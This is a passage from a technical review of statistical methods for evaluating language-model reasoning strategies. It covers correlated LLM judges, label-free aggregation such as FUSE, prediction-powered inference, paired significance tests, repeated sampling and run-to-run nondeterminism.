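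The accuracy of the strategy under test, $\theta$, follows from the share of answers that judge 1 passes, $p=\theta a_1+(1-\theta)(1-a_1)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives $(p+a_1-1)/(2a_1-1)$. If $a_1=0.9$ and judge 1 passes 74% of the answers, the strategy is 80% accurate.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreements, so the evaluator has to assume that most judges do better than chance. The full Dawid–Skene method also allows a judge to have different error rates on right and wrong answers. It starts with an initial estimate of which answers are right, uses it to estimate each judge's error rates, uses those rates to improve the estimate of which answers are right, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

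#### When the judges share a mistake

Now suppose only 60% of the answers are right. Another 20% are obviously wrong, and 20% contain a convincing mistake, which every judge treats exactly like a right answer. The judges also still make independent errors. The agreements are again 74%, 66% and 62%, and judge 1 again passes 74% of the answers, so the calculation gives the same results as before.

| | Estimate | Truth |
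|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 74% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 68% |
| Judge 3 | 70% | 62% |
| Strategy under test | 80% | 60% |

When judges have the same weakness, the calculation estimates the fraction of answers that look right to them. Adding more answers, or more judges with that weakness, would not expose the error. If a revision step turned obvious mistakes into convincing ones, estimated accuracy would rise even though actual accuracy had not. The method can rank strategies and estimate gains only to the extent that the judges err independently.

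There is little reason to expect language models to make independent errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (January 2026) attributes their shared failures to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. Measuring disagreement doesn't reveal these failures, because a unanimous panel shows zero uncertainty even when it is wrong, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out.

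### FUSE

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) is designed to reduce the damage from shared errors without using labels. It combines the scores of several verifiers to choose one answer from a pool. It assumes that more than half of the verifiers do better than chance, and that any three of them err independently, conditional on whether the answer is right.

Let a verdict be +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Let $\pi_j$ be the average of verifier $j$'s accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, and let $b$ be the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Under the independence assumption, the covariance of two verifiers' verdicts and the corresponding three-way quantity are

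$$\Sigma_{ij}=(1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)$$

$$T_{ijk}=-2b(1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(2\pi_k-1)$$

The first line generalizes the three-judge equations above. Dividing the second by the first leaves $-2b(2\pi_k-1)$, which depends only on verifier $k$. If the ratio changes with the choice of $i$ and $j$, the verifiers' errors can't be independent. FUSE uses this test as follows:

1. It turns each verifier's scores into passes and fails, with cut-offs that keep the ratios as constant as possible.
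2. It estimates each verifier's accuracy on right and wrong answers from the covariances.
3. For every set of three verifiers, it computes the probability that an answer is right, and averages these probabilities.
4. It fits a formula that predicts the result from the original scores, and returns the answer with the highest prediction.

The test can't catch every shared error. In the example with convincing mistakes, the ratios would stay constant however many judges there were.

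Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on the data from Weaver, the earlier method that needs a few labels, and on two harder datasets. In their comparison, Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions. The table gives the accuracy of the returned answer in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Random pick | Plurality vote | Average score | FUSE | Weaver | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 75.3 |
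| Llama 8B, GPQA Diamond | 28.3 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 46.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 49.9 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, olympiad problems | 53.3 | 57.7 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 62.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, HLE | 52.1 | – | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.2 | 100 |

On the Llama data, FUSE beat the plain average on all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and it also beat the Dawid–Skene method. The HLE result is much weaker, with FUSE recovering less than 5% of the gap between a random pick and perfect selection. Perfect selection would have scored 100%, because Lee and colleagues kept only questions with at least one right answer among the 50 attempts. Labels also had some influence on the design, since Lee and colleagues left out one refinement for not reliably improving selection accuracy.

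All of this concerns choosing among answers to one question. FUSE also estimates the share of correct answers as a by-product. That estimate could in principle be used to compare strategies, but Lee and colleagues don't test its accuracy, and they mention ranking models only as a future use.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges contains. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items. The reference was the majority view of 100 human annotators. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth roughly

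$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and they were right on 290 of them (90.9%).

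Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" are probably reasonable minority readings. The 22-point shortfall is therefore a poor guide to mathematics, where each problem has one right answer. On another of Kohli's datasets, where the panel scored 88.7%, the shortfall was 7.6 points, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.48 votes.

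Other studies from 2026 give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family adds more than a new prompt. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found that seven mostly older models were worth 2.58 independent votes on multiple-choice questions. The models' plurality vote scored 88.6%, below the best single model's 95.3%, even though at least one model was right on 99.8% of the questions.

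These correlations also affect rankings that treat the consensus of several models as the answer key. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how models with the same bias can outvote a better one. Its method first scores each model on whether it fills in the required parts of a response and on how similar in meaning its consecutive reasoning steps are. It then takes the most common answer among the top-scoring models as the reference and ranks every model by agreement with it.

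They report better rankings than earlier label-free methods, but the 16 models' scores on MMLU ranged widely, from 39.6% to 81.6%. Two strategies for the same model usually differ by a few points, and one could rank higher because of its format alone. The method may be able to sort models of very different ability, but it isn't designed to estimate a gain.

### Correcting a judge with 50 labels

A judge's bias does little harm if the evaluator can measure it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. A judge marks the answers to $n$ unlabelled questions and to $m$ labelled ones drawn at random from the same source. Let $\hat Y$ be 1 if the judge passes an answer and $Y$ be 1 if the answer is really right. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate of accuracy as

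$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j-Y_j\big)$$

The first average is the accuracy according to the judge, and the second is how much the judge overestimated accuracy on the labelled questions.

In our own example, the judge passes 780 of 1,000 unlabelled answers, or 78%. On 50 labelled questions, 35 answers are right, but the judge passes 41, because it accepts 8 wrong answers and rejects 2 right ones. It is too generous by 6/50, or 12 points, so the estimate is 66%. Its variance is

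$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y-Y)}{m}=\frac{0.172}{1000}+\frac{0.186}{50}=0.0039$$

which gives a standard error of 6.2 points. The 50 labels alone would have given 70%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. The thousand machine judgements have removed the judge's bias from the estimate but have hardly made it more precise, because the judge was wrong on 10 of the 50 labelled answers.

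A tuned version relies on the judge only as far as it deserves:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_m+\lambda\big(\bar{\hat Y}_n-\bar{\hat Y}_m\big)$$

The bars are averages over the labelled ($m$) or unlabelled ($n$) questions. At $\lambda=0$ the formula does not use the judge, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the original estimate. In this example the best $\lambda$ is about 0.56, which gives 67.8% with a standard error of 5.7 points, as precise as about 65 labels without a judge. If the judge had been wrong on only 2 of the 50, the standard error would have been about 3 points, as precise as about 200 labels.

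Evaluators of the strongest models may not have such a judge. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

An older correction estimates the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers separately, then solves for $\theta$ as in the three-judge example. Here the judge passes 33 of the 35 right answers but rejects only 7 of the 15 wrong ones, which gives an estimate of 60% with a standard error of about 12 points. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. However, the older correction can remain valid when the labelled questions are easier or harder than the new ones, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) emphasizes this advantage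 for a similar correction.

#### The difference between two strategies

To estimate a gain, the evaluator applies the same formula to differences. For each question, let $D$ be 1 if only strategy B is right, −1 if only strategy A is right, and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat D$ be the same quantity according to the judge. The estimated gain of B over A is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat D_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat D_j-D_j\big)$$

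One label per question is enough because the same label can be used to score both answers. Bias that affects A and B equally cancels out in the comparison, but a judge's bias toward longer or revised answers will still skew it.

Suppose the judge passes 78% of A's answers and 84% of B's, an apparent gain of 6 points. On the 50 labelled questions, B leads by five according to the judge but by only two according to the labels. The judge's bias is then 3/50, or 6 points, and the estimated gain is zero. If $\hat D$ was off by one on five of the 50 questions, the standard error is about 4.6 points, compared with 4.9 from the labels alone. Prediction-powered inference can rank strategies and estimate a gain, but 50 random labels are too few to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points.

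The evaluator can do better by choosing which questions to label. When A and B return the same answer, $D$ is zero and a label adds nothing. If they differ on 200 of 1,000 questions, all 50 labels can go to a random sample of those 200. If exactly one strategy is right on 60% of them, the standard error of the gain falls to about 1.9 points, even without a judge. (This requires answers short enough for a program to tell whether they match.)

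*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the same correction to measures of how well a system ranks documents, and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two production systems.

### Comparisons on GPQA Diamond that still need every label

In slides for the ICML 2026 talk *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, Zhang (2026) shows accurate estimates for ten models on GPQA Diamond. In the paper behind the slides, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the evaluator has a label for every question in the sample. The model may not know the answer, though the title suggests that the evaluator needs no answer key.

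For each question, the model under test gives an answer, which the evaluator marks with the key. Two solutions then come from other models, and the model under test says which it prefers. From the question, the two solutions and this preference, Gemini 3 Flash predicts the probability $\tau$ that the model under test answered correctly. Repeating the comparison with ten new pairs of solutions and averaging the predictions gives $m$. The estimate is

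$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf 1\{y_i=r_i\}-\tau_i+m_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the model's answer and $r_i$ the correct one. Since $\tau$ and $m$ have the same average, the correction adds no bias. It reduces noise if $\tau$ tends to be high when the model happens to answer correctly.

Dong and colleagues tested the correction on 50 of the 198 questions, treating accuracy on all 198 as the true value. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.0% on the 50, which the correction lowered to 88.8%; its true accuracy was 84.85%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 32.0%, which the correction raised to 37.6%; its true accuracy was 46.97%. The correction moved all ten estimates closer to the true values and, by our calculation, reduced the average error from 5.2 points to 2.3. For four of five models, the corrected estimate was also more accurate than averaging 12 answers per question with the same number of calls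 to the model under test.

The theory behind these results has a gap. The model answers the question and compares the solutions in separate calls, which should be independent for a fixed model and question. The preference should therefore carry no information about whether this particular answer was right. Luck in the choice of the 50 questions could explain part of the improvement, although Dong and colleagues also found improvements on two different samples of AIME 2025 problems. If the method holds up, it can rank strategies and estimate gains more precisely from a small labelled set, but it still needs the labels.

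### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

For research-level mathematics, even a few labels may be out of reach. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, published in February, score a solution by its consequences. They show it to a model as a worked example, ask the model to solve related questions whose answers are known, and count how often it succeeds. For a candidate solution $C$, a set $\mathcal N$ of related questions and $T$ tries at each,

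$$\hat U(C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|\,T}\sum_{q\in\mathcal N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_{q,t}$$

where $v_{q,t}$ is 1 if try $t$ at question $q$ gives the correct answer. They call this score consequence-based utility.

In one problem, the answer depends on counting certain subsets, called left cells, of an algebraic structure called $D_8$. The correct count is 11,504, but one wrong solution confuses left cells with another kind of object and gets 170. A related question is how many left cells a structure called $E_7$ has, and a model that copies this mistake will get that wrong too.

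Mathematicians wrote 70 such problems, each with one or two related questions and full solutions, for about $600 per set. For each problem, Son and colleagues collected nine solutions written by language models, four correct and five incorrect, so a random pick would be right 44% of the time. The table shows how often the top-scored solution was correct when the same model acted as an ordinary judge and when it solved the related questions. Each method used 64 runs per solution.

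| Model | As a judge | Consequence-based |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 62.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.3% | 75.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the share of comparisons in which a correct solution ranked above an incorrect one also rose, from 71.4% to 79.6%. Son and colleagues found that the new score was less affected by authoritative phrasing and other stylistic features that can mislead a judge.

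The score measures whether a solution's method carries over to related questions, which is not quite the same as correctness. In the pencil problem, the attempt that answered 19 used the right method but made a subtraction error, so it would probably help a model with a similar problem as much as a correct solution would. A correct solution that only cites a known theorem might help very little. The score also can't separate good solutions from bad ones if the model can solve the related questions without an example, or if it fails them whatever example it sees.

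Son and colleagues tested how well scores rank solutions to the same problem. An evaluator could compare two strategies by the average score of the solutions each returns, but nobody has shown that this ranks strategies correctly. This comparison also could not estimate a gain in accuracy, because a 10-point difference in success on related questions doesn't correspond to a fixed number of additional correct answers.

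## Testing whether a measured gain is more than chance

Even with a correct label for every question, a measured gain depends partly on luck. Another set of equally good questions would give a different result, and so might a second run on the same ones. The standard error measures how far an accuracy typically falls from the one the same procedure would have over all questions of that kind. For accuracy $a$ on $Q$ questions, each answered once,

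$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{Q}}$$

When a model scores 75% on a 30-question mathematics competition, the standard error is 7.9 points, and each question is worth 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true accuracy could be from about 60% to 90%. At the same accuracy on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, the standard error is 1.2 points.

### Comparing the two strategies question by question

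If two strategies each answered their own 30 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 7.9 = 11.2 points, and only a gain above 22 points would stand out from chance. But both strategies normally answer the same questions, and they tend to get the same ones right. If correctness changes on a share $c$ of the questions and the gain is $\Delta$, the standard error of the gain is

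$$\text{SE}_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{c-\Delta^2}{Q}}$$

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models each have 50% accuracy and only one of them is correct on 10% of the questions. Treating the two scores as independent would overstate the standard error of their difference by a factor of 2.2. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and finds that an unpaired test needs a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

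The usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's, from 1947. It needs only the counts of repaired and spoiled answers. If revision makes no difference on average, each changed answer is equally likely to be a repair or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. With $f$ repairs and $b$ losses, the exact two-sided p-value is

$$p=\frac{2}{2^{f+b}}\sum_{i=0}^{\min(f,b)}\binom{f+b}{i}$$

A paired test of two methods uses only the problems that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new method fixes $b$ problems and breaks $c$, the two-sided $p$-value is $p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i} / 2^{b+c}$ (or 1, if the formula gives more than 1). This is the chance that a fair coin, flipped once for each of these problems, would give a split at least this uneven. By convention, a result below 0.05 counts as significant. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic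 Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The formula gives $p$ = 0.039. The methods agree on the other 11 problems, which don't affect the result.

Suppose a revision step leaves a model with 8 fewer correct answers out of 200. If it spoiled 8 correct answers and repaired no wrong ones, $p$ = 2/2⁸ = 0.008. If it spoiled 14 and repaired 6, $p$ = 0.12. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but only the first result is significant.

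GPT-4's drop from 191 to 183 right answers in 2023 is a loss of the same size. With those totals, the model could have repaired anywhere from 0 to 9 wrong answers, and $p$ could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.17, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether the drop was significant.

For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, Zhang recorded 27 repairs and 31 losses. A fair coin tossed 58 times gives a split at least this uneven 69% of the time, so there is no evidence that revision changed the model's accuracy. Revision may still have had an effect, because the measured change of −0.3 points has a standard error of 0.6 and is consistent with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.8.

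*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) uses the test to separate two possible benefits of a second pass on GPQA. For one pair of models, solving the question again gained 14.6 points, with 45 questions improving and 16 getting worse ($p$ = 0.0003). The content of the first draft seemed to add another 4.5 points, with 16 questions improving and 7 getting worse ($p$ = 0.095). On a benchmark of about 200 questions, a gain of that size can easily be due to chance.

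#### How many questions a gain needs

In a two-sided sign test, five answers that all change from wrong to right give $p$ = 0.063, and six give $p$ = 0.031. On a 30-question competition, a method that never makes a right answer wrong must therefore correct at least six answers, a gain of 20 percentage points, for the gain in a single run to be significant at the 0.05 level.

An evaluator can work out in advance how many questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain $\Delta$ at the 5% level, Kotawala's formula comes to

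$$Q^*=7.85\,\frac{c-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If correctness changes on 10% of the questions, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 300 questions, a 2-point gain about 2,000 and a 1-point gain about 7,800. By this standard, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of an MMLU-Pro leaderboard were too small to detect with the benchmark's 12,032 questions.

Whether a result near 0.05 counts as significant can also depend on the version of the test. In Kotawala's comparison on 10,042 questions, the exact test gives $p$ = 0.054 and the common approximation gives 0.049. A one-sided test, which counts only improvements as evidence, halves the p-value when the method comes out ahead. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a one-sided test for its main benchmarks and reports no significance results for smaller ones, on the grounds that the test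 has too little power there. Revision can easily lower accuracy, so a two-sided test is the safer default. For small benchmarks, reporting the wide confidence interval would be more useful than omitting it.

### More attempts cannot replace more questions

Running every question many times improves a small benchmark's precision less than one might expect, because repeated attempts at a question all share its difficulty.

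Pick a question at random and make $n$ attempts. Let $s$ be the overall accuracy and $\rho$ the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same question. Each attempt has variance $s(1-s)$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of attempts adds a covariance of $\rho s(1-s)$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{n\,s(1-s)+n(n-1)\,\rho\,s(1-s)}{n^2}=\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

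The effective number of samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of attempts at different questions that would give the same precision. As with the panel of correlated judges, it approaches $1/\rho$ and never passes it. (This limit concerns the precision of a measured accuracy, unlike the modal ceiling, which limits the accuracy of a vote.)

In June 2026, Bay and Yearick estimated $\rho$ from released logs of two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH, with 10,000 attempts per question. The values ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so for estimating average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at one question are about as informative as one attempt at each of two questions. At $\rho$ = 0.5, going from one attempt to 10,000 at each of 30 questions reduces the standard error from 7.9 points to 5.6. One attempt at each of 60 questions would also give a standard error of 5.6 points.

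The correlation comes almost entirely from differences in question difficulty. Bay and Yearick also compared five sessions of the same model on MATH-500 and found that a question's success rate varied between sessions barely more than sampling noise would produce.

The effective number of "about two" applies to the accuracy of one strategy. For a gain, the relevant correlation is that of the differences between two strategies, which is often lower because a question that is hard for one strategy is usually hard for the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Prediction noise was typically larger in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction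 noise, so the correlation was typically below 0.2 and the effective number can exceed five.

Averaging over several runs helps a comparison detect smaller differences. For models at about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that a difference must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. With several runs, the evaluator first averages the difference on each question, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by $\sqrt Q$ to get the standard error. If the method being tested is a vote over 16 attempts, each run requires 16 new attempts.

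### These questions, or questions like them

Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the questions in the benchmark, as Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) do in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*. If the evaluation includes every question, the variance between questions adds no uncertainty to the measured accuracy. In their data, with one answer selected from 64, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in correctness.

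This doesn't contradict Bay and Yearick, because the two papers estimate different quantities. The variance of a measured accuracy over $Q$ questions with $n$ attempts each is

$$\text{new questions:}\quad\frac{s(1-s)}{Q}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)\qquad\qquad\text{fixed list:}\quad\frac{s(1-s)}{Q}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Only the first contains a term that more attempts can't reduce. With 30 questions, 75% accuracy and $\rho$ = 0.5, the standard errors in percentage points are:

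| Attempts per question | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For questions of this kind | 7.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| For these 30 questions | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

With 64 attempts per question, the evaluator can estimate the model's accuracy on these 30 problems to within about 1.4 points, but its accuracy on similar problems in general only to within about 11 points.

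Wang's examples of a fixed list are a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. The company's own 10,000 questions are also a fixed list. Most claims that a method improves reasoning are about questions nobody has asked yet, so they need the larger standard error. Kotawala notes that the gap between two models on the tested questions is a fixed quantity, so it needs no significance test. This is true for the recorded answers, but a system that samples its answers will score differently next time. The bottom row of the table measures that variation.

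### Choosing a budget from a curve

Papers on inference-time scaling often plot accuracy against the number of sampled answers, with a 95% interval at each point. Readers then pick the number where the curve peaks or levels off. But the intervals are pointwise, meaning that each has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy only if the number of samples was chosen before seeing the scores. A score picked because it looked good is probably inflated by chance, as it is when someone picks the best of many prompts. If 64 points on a curve had independent errors, there would be a 96% chance that at least one interval missed the true value. Neighbouring points share most of their samples, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

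A simultaneous band avoids the problem. If $\theta_k$ is the true accuracy with $k$ answers and $I_k$ is the interval at that point, the band satisfies

$$P(\theta_k\in I_k\ \text{for every}\ k\le K)\ \ge\ 0.95$$

The guarantee holds however the reader picks a point. It also lets the reader rule out any $k$ whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit on the curve.

Sarkar and Baichoo worked out how many answers such a band takes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, and what they cost. A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, wrote up to 64 answers at a time, and the system returned the one with the highest average log-probability. The band had to stay within 1/32, or 3.1 percentage points, of the estimate at all 64 points on the curve, with 95% confidence for these 100 questions. Drawing the curve without a band takes 6,400 answers. A standard design that fixes the number of answers beforehand and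 uses exact binomial intervals takes 192,000 and costs $4.61. Their method took 79,133 answers on average over three runs, or $1.91.

The standard design costs more because its intervals give no credit for revisiting the same questions. The new method works in pairs of rounds:

1. The model writes two fresh sets of answers to every question, and the program selects one answer from each set at every $k$.
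2. The program counts the questions on which one selected answer is right and the other wrong. If the chance of a right answer is $p$, this happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice the variance within the question.
3. It narrows the band according to that variance. Once the largest values of $k$ have narrow enough intervals, later sets can be shorter.

On 185 stored sets of scored answers, Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed a median of 0.74 times as many answers as the most efficient competing method with a guarantee. The advantage depends on the precision required. When they doubled the allowed half-width to 1/16, their method needed more answers than the competing method on every set, with a median of 1.40 times as many.

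They also report that an ordinary 95% bootstrap band, made by resampling answers within each question, missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), slightly more than the expected 5%. The main reason to prefer their band is that it comes with a proof.

Even 79,133 answers are too few to reliably confirm a gain of about 3 points. On a separate reference set of more than 400,000 answers, selection by log-probability raised accuracy from 73.6% with one answer to 76.7% with 64. With the smaller set, the intervals extend up to 3.1 points either way, so two of them can easily overlap when the gain is only 3.1 points. The smaller set was large enough to establish that pass@64 was more than 12 points above the accuracy of the selected answers.

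The guarantee also covers only those 100 questions. To extend it to new ones, Sarkar and Baichoo widen the band on each side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2Q}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the extra chance of error. With 64 points, 100 questions and $\alpha$ = 0.05, this adds 19.8 points. Keeping the addition to 3.1 points would take about 4,000 questions. The formula is cautious, but it shows how little a precise curve on 100 questions guarantees about others.

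### When the same evaluation gives a different score

Greedy decoding, in which the model picks its most likely word at every step, can produce different outputs from the same prompt, though many evaluators use it expecting the same output every time. Rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and these errors vary with the hardware and batching, which affect the order in which the computer adds numbers.

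Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect by running four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many questions are processed together). The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of greedy accuracy across the 12 combinations for the common 16-bit number format BF16 and the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

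| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two reasoning models, which write the longest responses, vary most. With a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the scores of a baseline and a method run on different machines would differ by about ten points on average even if the method did nothing. The standard deviation is so large partly because AIME has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems.

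In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) found that the same model and prompt produce different outputs in two 16-bit formats, even on identical hardware. Recomputing only the closest decisions in FP32 raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 points on one type of processor, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more.

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs and reporting the mean with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. When they averaged sampled runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME in BF16, the standard deviation across machine settings was 1.72 points with 16 runs and 0.37 points with 64. The two strategies being compared should also run on the same hardware with the same settings.

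The spread between reruns shouldn't be the only error bar, because every rerun uses the same questions. Wang gives the example of two models that give the same answers on every run and score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Their scores don't vary between reruns, but the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about five.

### What a bootstrap over questions leaves out

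Many papers compute their confidence intervals with a bootstrap over questions. The bootstrap draws $Q$ questions at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recomputes the gain. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When comparing two strategies, the bootstrap has to keep both strategies' answers to a question together in each draw.

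Hariri and colleagues point out that this procedure reuses the recorded attempts. It doesn't draw new attempts, call the judge again or repeat the computation on another machine, so the interval shows only how much the result might vary with different questions and everything else fixed. We think this matters less for random variation that affects each question separately, because that variation also makes the recorded results differ more between questions, which widens the interval. The interval doesn't account for anything that shifts the results on many questions together, such as the wording of the judge's prompt or a server setting.

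It also assumes that the questions are unrelated. MMLU-Pro questions on the same subject tend to have similar results, and when Kotawala accounted for this, the number of unresolved gaps in the top ten rose from 4 to 6 out of 9.

A bootstrap interval also doesn't account for the choice of which run to report or for a fault in the setup. Zhang gives an interval of 22.9 to 28.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B's gain from revision on GSM8K, and states that it leaves out uncertainty from selecting the run. The gain is too large to be chance, but it starts from a suspicious first accuracy of 17.4%, and resampling the same questions repeats any fault that produced that figure.

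Hariri and colleagues recommend measuring the variation from new attempts, judge calls and numerical computation by independently rerunning the whole procedure, or by using a resampling scheme that covers those stages. Each repetition has to redo the selection and stopping decisions, because resampling only the final scores can make the interval too narrow.
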